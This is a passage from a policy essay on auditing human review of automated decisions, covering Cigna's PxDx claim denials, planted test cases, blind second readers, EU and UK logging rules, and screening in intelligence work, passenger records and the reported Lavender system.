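ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 on how Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, denied certain claims. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna had a list, known as PxDx, of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. Software flagged claims that didn't match, and former employees said that company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 such denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total.

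An auditor could tell without the timings that one medical director spent less than a minute, on average, on each claim denied. The director denied about 60,000 claims in one month. Spending one minute on each would have taken 1,000 hours, and a 31-day month has 744.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody was denied care because the reviews took place after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the figures.

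Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, defended it by saying that it identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that having doctors review each one by hand would be expensive and inefficient. People who judge a process by its results might agree with him, if the list is accurate. But by that argument the doctor's signature adds nothing, and the insurer should say that software made the decision.

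The timings don't show how many of the denials were wrong. Appeals offer some evidence, but Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal against a PxDx denial. In Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, a separate part of its business that mostly covers older Americans, patients appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and about 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to figures from a congressional committee chair that ProPublica reported. So about 16% of those refusals were overturned. The true share of mistakes could be much higher, or not far above 16% if the people with the strongest cases were the ones who appealed.

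One patient, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, did challenge the PxDx denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no previous deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary.

Patients also sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their class action go ahead. Cigna had argued that it met the health plans' requirement for a medical director's decision because its doctors used the system. Courthouse News reported that the judge rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". A judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so he ruled on what the plans require, not on what Cigna's doctors did. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims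 Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) notes that he also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, though the plaintiffs could amend them. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied breaking the law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The case is still open. In August, the two sides proposed to finish their written arguments by mid-March 2027 on whether it can proceed as a class action, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The court had earlier set a trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, so the plaintiffs may eventually learn a good deal about how the doctors worked. They could hardly have learned this from their denial letters. One plaintiff says he learned only from ProPublica's article that Cigna had used PxDx, according to the same court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying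 in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

Few organisations will have figures as extreme as Cigna's, and an average can hide rushed reviews. A reviewer who spends nine minutes on each of 100 cases and under seven seconds on each of the other 900 can average one minute per case. An auditor should therefore look at the whole spread of times, and separately at high-ranked and low-ranked cases.

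No single review time is right for every case. A radiologist may need only a few seconds for a normal chest film, while a benefits claim can take an hour. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft suggests going through the process several times with reviewers to estimate how long a decision usually takes. An auditor can use that estimate as a baseline. Times far below it suggest that nobody read the file, but a long time may only mean that the reviewer left the file open while doing something else.

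### Planted test cases

The two banks described earlier each refuse 980 of 1,000 low-scoring applicants. Underwriters at the first bank read every file, while those at the second just click "refuse". An auditor could distinguish them by planting 100 sound applications with falsely low scores at each bank. If the first bank's underwriters approve 80 and the second's approve three, the auditor has good evidence about which bank's underwriters are making the decisions.

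Airports test their X-ray screeners this way with Threat Image Projection. The software adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. It records a hit if the screener presses a button to report the threat, and a miss if the screener lets the bag through. The passenger needn't be delayed or know about the test.

For n planted cases and a catch rate of p, the margin of error is about

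1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

| Planted cases | Margin around a catch rate of 80% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25 percentage points |
| 25 | 16 points |
| 100 | 8 points |
| 400 | 4 points |

An agency whose reviewers open 1,000 items a day could plant ten test cases a day, which would add about 1% to their reading and produce 100 cases in ten working days. That would be enough to measure the team's performance but not each reviewer's. If ten people shared the 100 cases, each would see only ten, and a reviewer who caught six might be as good as one who caught nine.

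Planted cases may also improve the review they measure, because making threats less rare should weaken the prevalence effect. Practice images had this effect on people who labelled blood cells on DiagnosUs, but that is only indirect evidence about airports. An airport can't easily check whether projected threats help its staff find real weapons, because it has no count of the weapons they missed.

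Because of the same effect, test results can overstate how well a team performs. In the running example, the last 500 items that reviewers see contain ten that matter, or 2%. If an agency plants 25 threats among them, the share rises to almost 7%. Reviewers may then pay more attention, in which case the measured catch rate will hold only while the agency keeps planting threats. To learn how reviewers perform on an ordinary day, an agency should plant few threats and collect results for longer.

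Planted cases also have to resemble real ones. Reviewers who see the same fictional gun every month will learn to recognise it. A false loan application may stand out because it has no typing errors or the bank statements are too tidy. The best planted cases are probably old ones with known outcomes, disguised and given a new score. Some should be harmless cases with high scores, and others should be correctly scored. The correctly scored cases also provide the value of w in the override formula.

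Even a realistic test covers only the mistakes its designers thought of. Designers who haven't imagined a threat written as a song lyric won't plant one. So a good result on planted cases complements a random sample of real cases but doesn't replace it.

An agency can also plant cases at the point where material arrives, so that the machine has to rank them. Suppose it plants 100 fictional threats, 75 reach reviewers and the reviewers catch 60. The estimated recall of the whole process is then 60%, give or take ten points. This takes far less effort than reading the 23,000 unshown items that a random sample might require. However, the estimate applies only to threats like the fictional ones. If the agency's staff write the planted cases in plain English, the test won't show whether the model handles a dialect badly.

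A planted bomb threat must not send police to somebody's home, and a fictional job applicant must not take a real one's interview. The software should remove each test case after the reviewer decides and before anyone acts on it. The EDPS checklist recommends planting anomalies only where this won't harm the reviewers' performance or affect individuals.

### Second readers, hidden scores and changed ranks

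An organisation that can't write convincing test cases can still have a second person review real ones without seeing the first person's decision. The EDPS checklist includes recording how often the two agree, but their agreement on flagged cases is more informative than their agreement overall. Two people who each flagged 2% of cases at random would still agree on about 96% of them, because both would dismiss nearly every case.

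Two blind readers also make it possible to estimate what both of them missed. The method comes from ecologists, who count the fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch:

total ≈ found by the first × found by the second ÷ found by both.

Suppose two reviewers read all 1,000 shown items in the running example, and each independently finds 120 of the 150 that matter. They will have about 96 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 120 × 120 ÷ 96, or 150. Together the reviewers have found 144, so about six are still to be found.

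The estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same items. If both miss the same 30 and find the same 120, the formula will put the number of missed items at zero. Two people who have seen the same low score are especially likely to make the same mistake, so the second reader shouldn't see the score either.

Hiding the score also tests how much reviewers rely on it. Both the EDPS and the Dutch regulator recommend that reviewers regularly decide some cases without the machine. Suppose underwriters approve 30% of a random set of files when they can't see the scores, while their colleagues approve 2% of a similar set with low scores attached. Underwriters who see the scores are then leaving most of the decision to them, whatever they say about their independence. The bank would need the outcomes to know which group is right. If the unaided decisions are much worse, the bank may have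 good reason to rely on the score, but it should then treat the decisions as automated.

An agency can test the influence of rank by showing the same item in different positions to different reviewers, so that nobody sees an item twice and recognises it. For example, it could place each of 100 items near the top of one reviewer's list and near the bottom of another's. If reviewers escalate 70 of them from the top and 40 from the bottom, position alone accounts for 30 percentage points, give or take about 13.

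Reviewers can reasonably treat an item somewhat differently depending on its score, because a good score contains information that deserves some weight in borderline cases. The test is more revealing for items with a clear answer. If reviewers dismiss an explicit threat to kill someone because it appears 950th, they aren't really reviewing it. The fault in the Allegheny County scores was an accidental version of this test, and the hotline staff did well on the most serious referrals.

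### What regulators ask organisations to record

The EU's AI Act requires less than the log described here. Under Article 12, developers must build high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace faults and monitor how the system works. Developers and the organisations that use the systems must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Banks keep them with the records that financial regulation already requires. These duties are postponed to December 2027 for credit scoring and recruitment.

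The Act specifies what logs must record about reviewers only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. A lender could probably comply by recording its system's inputs and scores, without recording how long an underwriter looked at a file or what they opened. Six months is also too short to learn many outcomes. A borrower may fall behind in the second year of a loan, and the Swedish screening trial had to wait up to two years to count the cancers that appeared between screenings.

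The voluntary EDPS checklist is much closer to what an auditor needs. Institutions that follow it record and analyse every override, and measure how quickly and accurately reviewers respond to planted anomalies. Auditors should sample logs with different outcomes, such as approvals and refusals. An independent auditor should examine the reviewers' role as well as the software. When an institution updates the system, it should reassess its oversight procedures, because reviewers may have learned to watch for the old version's mistakes.

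The Dutch regulator's guide is voluntary too. Its March 2025 draft recommends recurring "mystery shopping", in which the organisation feeds reviewers misleading data or results and checks whether they notice. It also suggests mixing in random people whom the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers can't assume everyone in the queue is suspicious, and counting complaints, objections and requests for human intervention. During the consultation, respondents stressed the need to document when reviewers disagree with the algorithm, according to PPC Land. The final version appeared that July (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Better decision-making with AI*, 2025).

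### Staff who perform for the metric

People change their behaviour when they know what their managers count. Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled, which probably did not encourage them to open files. Targets meant to show careful review can also fail, because reviewers can meet them without reviewing carefully. They could leave each file on the screen for a required minimum of 60 seconds while doing something else, or click on every document if the company counted how many they opened. A target for overrides would be worse, because reviewers who met a 2% target by reversing cases at random would raise errors in the earlier example from 50 to 68.

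This is a strong objection to setting targets for time, clicks or overrides, but a weaker one to recording them, because auditors can use the figures to decide which files to read without affecting anybody's pay. Auditors can also compare figures that are hard to fake at the same time. For example, a reviewer who leaves files open without reading them will have acceptable review times but still miss the planted cases.

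Planted cases are harder to game, because the simplest way to catch them is to read carefully. But staff can warn each other about them, or escalate anything that looks like a test and hurry through the rest. An agency can reduce this by changing the cases often and having outsiders write them. It should also check real decisions from the same week. If reviewers catch 90% of planted threats, but an expert rereads a sample of their dismissals and finds far more misses than that rate implies, the reviewers have probably learned to spot the tests.

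### Logging as workplace surveillance

A log of every file a reviewer opens, and for how many seconds, also records their working day in detail. Managers could use it to make reviewers work faster or to discipline them, and reviewers who fear this may stop disagreeing with the machine.

There is some evidence that logging discourages reviewers from overriding the algorithm. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draft, when Poland's employment service introduced its system for sorting job seekers, the staff handbook said the software would record any change staff made. A trainer who had helped design the tool warned advisers not to correct people's profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to "explain themselves". Advisers rarely went against the algorithm. The draft accepts that monitoring can discourage overrides in this way, and says the effect depends partly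 on how an organisation conducts and explains the monitoring.

In the Polish system, advisers had to explain themselves only if they disagreed with the machine, so accepting its answer was the safe choice. An organisation can avoid this by requiring a short reason for every decision, whether or not it agrees with the machine. Agreeing then takes as much effort as overriding, and an unusual number of hasty agreements attracts as much attention as an unusual number of overrides.

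Who can see reviewers' names also matters. The log could identify reviewers by a code, with an independent auditor holding the key and managers seeing results for the whole team. Managers would lose little, since ten test cases provide little information about one person. The auditor could still investigate someone who closed 60,000 cases in a month, and could first check whether that person's managers had asked for that pace. The EDPS checklist similarly says that failures should lead to a review of the system and not to "scapegoating".

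The law also gives reviewers some protection. Data protection rules cover records about staff as well as applicants. The AI Act classes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, so an employer that used AI to grade its reviewers from these logs could take on a second set of duties, including telling the reviewers and their representatives before using the system.

These protections work only if the employer keeps to them, and staff who distrust their employer have reason to doubt that it will. But reviewers are also at risk without a log. If a missed threat leads to a death, investigators will find the name of the person who closed the tip. That person may need the log to prove that the tip was 900th in the queue, that the machine's summary left out the threat, and that the daily quota allowed 20 seconds to read it.

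## Whether these methods work for intelligence and border screening

An intelligence agency can log and test its analysts in much the same way as a bank tests its underwriters. Checking the items that analysts never see is harder, because most are the private messages of people who have done nothing wrong. Loan and job applicants can suffer because nobody opened their file, but for most people whose messages an agency collects, the harm comes from having them read.

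| | A high score | A low score |
|---|---|---|
| Loan application | The applicant probably gets the loan | The lender may refuse it unread |
| Breast scan in the Swedish trial | Two radiologists read it | One radiologist reads it |
| Intercepted message | An analyst may read it | It stays private, but a threat in it may go unnoticed |
| Air passenger's booking | An officer examines the details | The passenger travels as usual, but may be dangerous |

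### How GCHQ narrows what its analysts read

Perhaps the most detailed official account of this filtering is still *Privacy and Security* (2015), by the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament, a group of UK politicians with access to classified material. The committee examined GCHQ, the UK's electronic surveillance agency, after documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 led to claims that the agency was collecting everyone's communications.

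About 100,000 channels in fibre-optic cables carried the internet's core traffic. GCHQ tapped a small percentage of them, choosing those it thought most likely to carry useful intelligence. Two main systems then filtered the traffic.

One system compared the traffic with a list of known targets' identifiers, kept anything that matched and discarded the rest. Analysts still had too much to read, so they picked out what seemed most useful and never looked at the "vast majority" of the matches.

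In 2015, the other system worked on fewer channels. Its first rules discarded most of the traffic, and searches for combinations of characteristics then produced a list of items. Analysts ranked these items themselves by likely value before opening a few. The software did not let them open anything that was not on the list.

The published version does not give the share of items that analysts read, because asterisks replace nearly all the figures. One sentence gives the daily number as "*** thousand", so it was at least in the thousands.

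A firmer figure is available for a different programme, PRESTON, which intercepts the communications of people and organisations named on UK warrants. The Intercept (2016) described a leaked top-secret study from 2009, which reported that PRESTON had collected more than 5 million communications in six months and that the authorities had not viewed 97% of them. They therefore viewed roughly 150,000, or about 800 a day. Some of the rest may have been automatic traffic with nothing to read, but all of it involved targets whom a minister had approved for surveillance.

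The committee noted that searching on several criteria at once "considerably reduced" the odds of a false positive. Searching this way also makes the software more likely to miss real threats. If a search has four criteria and each independently fits 90% of real threats, only about 66% of those threats will fit all four, and the software will hide the other 34% from analysts. The published text gives no estimate of such misses.

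The committee asked GCHQ for examples to find out whether bulk interception worked, and the classified case studies it received helped convince it that the capability was valuable. Such examples can show that the system finds threats other methods would miss, but not how many threats it discards.

Little is public about how agencies have added machine learning since then. In a contribution to about:intel's *Will AI solve the "information overload" challenge for intelligence agencies?*, GCHQ wrote that AI would be "central to our future". It has promised that AI will support its analysts, not replace them, according to *On Her Majesty’s Secret Algorithm*. In September 2026, the head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency (NSA) said the agency was looking at how to use AI so that "we could triage so much more" (Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*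 (2026)). None of these statements explains how a model would rank items or how many it would keep from analysts. More is public about how the FBI ranks tips than about any ranking at GCHQ or the NSA.

### A person checks every airline match

EU law on air passengers is much more specific about what human reviewers must do. Before a flight into or out of the EU, the airline sends its booking data, known as passenger name records or PNR, to a national passenger information unit. The records include itineraries, contact details, and payment and baggage information. Software compares them with watch lists and with criteria that may suggest terrorism or serious crime. An officer must review any match before the unit can pass the case to the police or another authority.

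A Belgian human rights group challenged the system in 2017. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the EU directive behind it, but only on a strict reading of what the directive allows.

The CJEU had figures showing that in 2018 and 2019, officers found that at least five out of every six people the software flagged were incorrect matches. So at most 17% were correct, close to the 15% of shown items that matter in the running example. The court held that, with so many errors, the system's suitability "essentially depends" on the human check working properly.

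It therefore set requirements for that check. Each unit needs clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, so that officers treat similar passengers alike. Officers must also look for signs that the software is discriminating. The unit must not pass a match on unless the review finds grounds for reasonable suspicion. The authorities can't base a decision that significantly affects a passenger on the software's result alone, and if the officer disagrees with the software, they must prefer the officer's conclusion.

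The unit must keep records of all this processing, including the human review. Its data protection officer has access to all the data, the criteria and the watch lists, and the national regulator can audit them.

These rules resemble the ICO's five criteria, but they also specify the standard of evidence the reviewer should apply. The error figures suggest that officers did more than approve matches, since they rejected most of them. Some of the wrong matches may have been easy to spot, for example if a passenger shared a name with someone on a watch list but had a different date of birth. The figures don't show how many correct matches the officers rejected.

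The CJEU also limited the kind of software a unit can use. The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and the court held that this rules out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. The court was concerned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the officer may have nothing to check and the passenger may be unable to challenge the result in court. *The grand gala of PNR litigations*, a commentary on the case, likewise warns that opaque automated processing weakens people's legal remedies.

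It is less clear whether a unit could use a model that had learned from past cases but no longer changed. On a narrow reading it could, if people approved every update, because the model would not be modifying itself. However, a fixed model with millions of weights can be as hard to explain as one that keeps learning, so the court's reasons would still count against it. A unit would face less legal risk if it used machine learning to suggest criteria, which people then tested and wrote down as ordinary rules.

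### Passengers the software does not flag

The duty of human review covers only matches, so no officer has to look at passengers whom the software did not flag. The court also did not require units to estimate how many of those passengers were dangerous. It accepted that false negatives could limit the system's usefulness, but thought the system was still suitable because it had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. When units review their criteria, they must use their experience to reduce false positives in particular.

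Other parts of the judgment would make misses hard to measure. Once the software has cleared a passenger, the authorities can normally re-examine the booking only if new circumstances justify it and a court or independent body approves the request. Random selection for an audit probably wouldn't count as a new circumstance. After six months, the unit can't keep data on passengers about whom nothing suspicious has emerged, according to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). Many plots could take longer than that to discover.

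The data protection officer and the regulator could probably examine cleared passengers' records within the six months, since their access isn't limited to matches. They might find, for instance, that the software rarely recognises names written in a certain alphabet. But they would learn little about missed terrorists by reading bookings, because a dangerous passenger's booking may look like anyone else's.

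The court had good reason to limit re-examination. It regarded screening everyone who flies as a serious interference with privacy, and nearly all passengers are innocent. As a result, people the software wrongly flags are strongly protected, but there is very little evidence about the people it missed.

The judgment is also limited to a directive on terrorism and serious crime. The court held that countries can't use data collected under the directive for other purposes, such as the general monitoring work of intelligence services. The judgment does not address how those services should review what they intercept by other means.

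### Searching without typing a name

In the US, some of the main safeguards on intercepted messages depend on what an analyst types. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the NSA target foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The programme had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. It also collects Americans' messages when they communicate with a target.

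Special rules apply when staff search this material for an American. They have to enter a name, email address or other identifier, and the system records each term so auditors can check whether the search had a proper purpose. Such checks have found serious abuses. The court that supervises the programme called the FBI's violations "persistent and widespread", and they included searches for people arrested during protests.

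Just Security argues that large language models weaken this safeguard because they can search by meaning. If an analyst asks a model who is organising a protest, the model could identify an American whose messages never use the word "protest", even though nobody entered that person's name. An auditor who later checked the log of search terms would not find the name. A model can also write and run its own follow-up searches.

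According to the article, models could weaken other safeguards in similar ways. Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and analysts must request the name if they want it. A model that compares several reports might identify USP1 without a request. Agencies must delete most information about Americans after five years unless a senior official decides that it serves an authorised intelligence need. A model could draft thousands of justifications for keeping messages, far more than an official could consider carefully.

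These arguments are about what the technology makes possible. The article doesn't identify an agency that has used a language model this way, and any analysis the supervising court has done of AI in the programme is classified.

An agency could close much of the gap in the query log by recording the analyst's question, every search the model generated, every item returned and every item the analyst opened. Auditors could then look up an American by name and see which searches had led to that person. The agency could also apply the rules for search terms to the results, so that the software withheld an American's messages until the analyst had justified seeing them. But the software would first have to work out which people in the results were American, which might require the agency to gather more information about them.

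Congress let Section 702 lapse in June 2026, but collection has continued because a court authorises it for a year at a time. Companies must keep handing over messages until the court's authorisation runs out (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). It expires on 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

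In November, the senior Democrats on the two congressional intelligence committees were pushing for renewal before the new Congress took over. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports that supporters wanted to use the annual defence bill. Senator Ron Wyden and other critics oppose renewal without major reforms and have long wanted a warrant requirement. If that requirement applied only when someone typed an American's name, it would have the same gap as the query log.

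Congress has even less influence over collection under Executive Order 12333, which allows agencies to gather communications abroad in bulk. No court supervises that collection, and the executive branch writes its own rules for searching the communications.

### Whether a machine's reading is an intrusion

Before an analyst opens anything, software has usually scanned a great many messages. People disagree about whether the scan itself invades anyone's privacy.

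Four campaign groups told the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament that collection was intrusive even if neither a computer nor a person looked at the contents, and that it had a chilling effect on society. Campaigners held to this position when the committee asked whether they would accept that some attacks might happen as a result. "That is the price you pay to live in a free society," said Isabella Sankey of the group Liberty.

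The committee rejected that trade-off. It thought agencies could not discover unknown threats without some form of bulk collection, and it was reassured that people read so little of the material. The government also stressed that its agencies might have to sift large sources "without looking at the vast majority" of what they held.

The CJEU agrees with the campaigners about what counts as an intrusion but, unlike them, accepts that a government can justify one if it is necessary and proportionate. In the passenger case, it held that giving personal data to a public authority interferes with people's rights, whatever the authority does with the data and even if no one is inconvenienced.

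The government's position has some merit, because nobody learns anything about the sender of a message that a filter discards. Email providers' spam filters also scan private messages, and few people feel that somebody has read their email as a result.

But a person can suffer consequences without anyone reading their messages, for instance if a high score leads officers to question them at an airport. People may also avoid certain subjects if they know a machine is scanning what they write. The committee was surprised to learn that GCHQ got most of the value of bulk interception from information associated with messages, not from reading them. It would be odd to treat the automated analysis as trivial if it produces most of the intelligence.

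Language models make the government's distinction harder to maintain. A filter that looks for one email address detects only whether that address appears, while a model can interpret hints and slang, combine thousands of messages and describe a person's beliefs and friendships. An analyst might learn more about someone from one paragraph written by the model than from a dozen of that person's emails.

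The answer also affects how much an audit intrudes on privacy. In the running example, reviewers already read 850 harmless items among the 1,000 they open. Auditing a random sample of 1,000 unshown items would more than double the number of harmless items read. Auditing the 23,000 needed for a reasonably precise estimate of the misses would multiply that number by about 28. If privacy is lost only when a person looks, the audit would be far more intrusive than the review it was checking. If the scan has already intruded on everyone in the pile, the audit adds proportionately less, and the agency has a stronger duty to show that the scan achieves something. The view that scanning itself intrudes seems more convincing when a language model has interpreted every message, though most people would probably still mind more if a stranger read theirs.

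### What carries over from credit and medicine

The methods that test reviewers on the items they open also work fairly well for intelligence and border screening. Timing records, hidden scores and blind second readings expose few extra messages, although only staff with the right clearance can take part.

Measuring what the ranking missed is much harder, partly because agencies have no record of outcomes comparable to a cancer registry. Just Security points out that even after an attack by someone the model never flagged, the agency can't tell whether the model failed or the attack was impossible to foresee.

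This problem is worse for predictions about people than for rankings of messages. An analyst can read a message and judge whether it discusses a bomb, much as a lawyer judges whether a document is relevant, but can't establish by reading it whether the writer was serious. An agency could therefore more easily audit a model that looks for messages about attacks than one that scores people by how likely they are to carry out an attack.

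Complaints can't fill the gap because, unlike a borrower who has been refused a loan, people seldom know that an agency has read their messages, even in the UK, which has a tribunal for complaints about surveillance. The CJEU said that air passengers must be able to understand how the screening criteria work, though not necessarily see them, so that they can decide whether to go to court. That may help a passenger whom police have stopped, but not someone harmed by a passenger whom the software cleared.

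The people agencies look for also change their behaviour. A terrorist who knows what a model detects can switch to code words, images or another language, whereas a tumour can't disguise itself to evade a program. If an agency combines small daily samples over most of a year, its targets may be communicating quite differently by the end. Well-disguised messages may also end up at the very bottom of the ranking, where reviewers read least if an audit concentrates on items near the cut-off.

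For the same reason, agencies can't be as open as Green would like. A bank can publish much of how it uses a score with little danger, but an agency that published its criteria and the kinds of threat it tends to miss would help people evade it.

Drawing a random sample may not be possible. GCHQ's first system discarded everything that didn't match a known target, so there were no rejected messages left to sample. To check for misses, GCHQ would have had to keep some of the messages the filter was supposed to discard. In the second system, analysts could not open items outside the list. The law also allowed GCHQ to examine only material in categories a minister had approved, and most randomly chosen messages would presumably have fallen outside those categories.

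The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 replaced those rules, and warrants for bulk interception now specify "operational purposes". The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which inspects the use of surveillance powers in the UK, writes in its *Annual Report 2024* that the intelligence agencies rely on the full range of purposes in the vast majority of their bulk warrants. IPCO has been discussing with the government whether the purposes for bulk interception should be more specific. Broad purposes might permit an audit sample, but they would also place fewer limits on what else analysts could read. Parliament could instead explicitly authorise sampling, cap the number of items, and ban their use for anything except the audit.

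### Reports of a sample check in Gaza

The best-known account of an intelligence organisation relying on a sample concerns the Israeli military. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

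According to the officers, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and found the system about 90% accurate. The army then approved its widespread use. After that, an officer might spend only about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male.

The military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It said its information systems were "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process", and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without records of what the officers opened and how long they spent on it.

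If the account is right, the sample of 400 people was large enough to measure average accuracy, with a margin of about three percentage points around 90%. But 90% accuracy among 37,000 people means about 3,700 were wrongly marked, and only someone who examined each person's case properly could have identified them. A 20-second check that the target was male would have caught almost none of these errors, except where the wrongly marked person was a woman.

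There are also reasons to doubt the 90% figure. The staff who checked Lavender's results presumably compared them with other intelligence, which could have been wrong too. One officer said the number of people marked changed depending on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. A sample taken at one threshold is weak evidence of accuracy at a lower one.

A 10% error rate would be excellent for forwarding tips to the police, but it cannot justify skipping individual review when the result is a bombing. The CJEU did not treat accuracy as a substitute for review even at airports, where a flagged person has much less at stake. The court's concern about the number of false matches made human review more important, but the rule against acting on an automated result alone has no exception for accurate systems.

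### Tests that expose fewer people

An agency can plant fictional messages to learn something about what it misses without reading innocent people's messages. Messages planted just after collection test the searches, the ranking and the analysts. To test the choice of cables and the first filter, someone would have to actually send a message over the internet, perhaps from a test account abroad, and see whether it reached an analyst.

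Border units could test watch-list software especially well, because they know which bookings it should match. A unit could create 100 fictional bookings with different spellings of names on the list and count how many the software matched. If it matched 80, the unit could check the other 20 to see which spellings it missed. This test wouldn't show how many dangerous people are missing from the list.

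A separate team could keep invented threats realistic by studying how targets communicate now. After a real attack, the team could also use disguised copies of the attacker's earlier messages, if the agency had collected and kept them.

Someone would still need to read some of the real unshown items to find threats that nobody thought to invent. Auditors with security clearance could do this without making the material public. In the running example, reading 5,800 items could rule out 50 or more misses, and one auditor could read them in about five to eight days. That seems feasible, although the auditor would need an analyst's knowledge to recognise an indirect threat.

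IPCO already has inspectors who visit the agencies. It carried out 393 inspections in 2024, 36 of them covering the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence. It can also call on a panel of six technical experts, described in Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*. A cleared auditor is still a stranger reading private messages, so the software should remove names where it can. The auditor should also not be allowed to pass on what they read, except for threats to life. Without that restriction, an audit could become a way to search people's messages at random for minor offences.

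Direct access to an agency's logs would intrude less. Without reading any messages, an overseer could count how many items nobody opened, see whether messages in one language nearly always rank low, and check how long analysts spend on each item. The overseer could also draw any audit sample from the full log, so the agency couldn't select favourable items. The parliamentary committee had broad access to secret material in 2015, but it credited many of its figures on GCHQ's filtering to written evidence from GCHQ. An overseer with the logs could recalculate such figures independently.

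Logs can't show whether an unread message mattered. The public would also still have to trust the overseer's conclusions. The overseer could make them easier to trust by agreeing a minimum standard with the agency in advance, such as catching 70% of planted threats, and publishing only whether the agency met it. Potential attackers would learn little from a pass, but a fail would be harder to announce because it could encourage them before the agency had fixed the problem.
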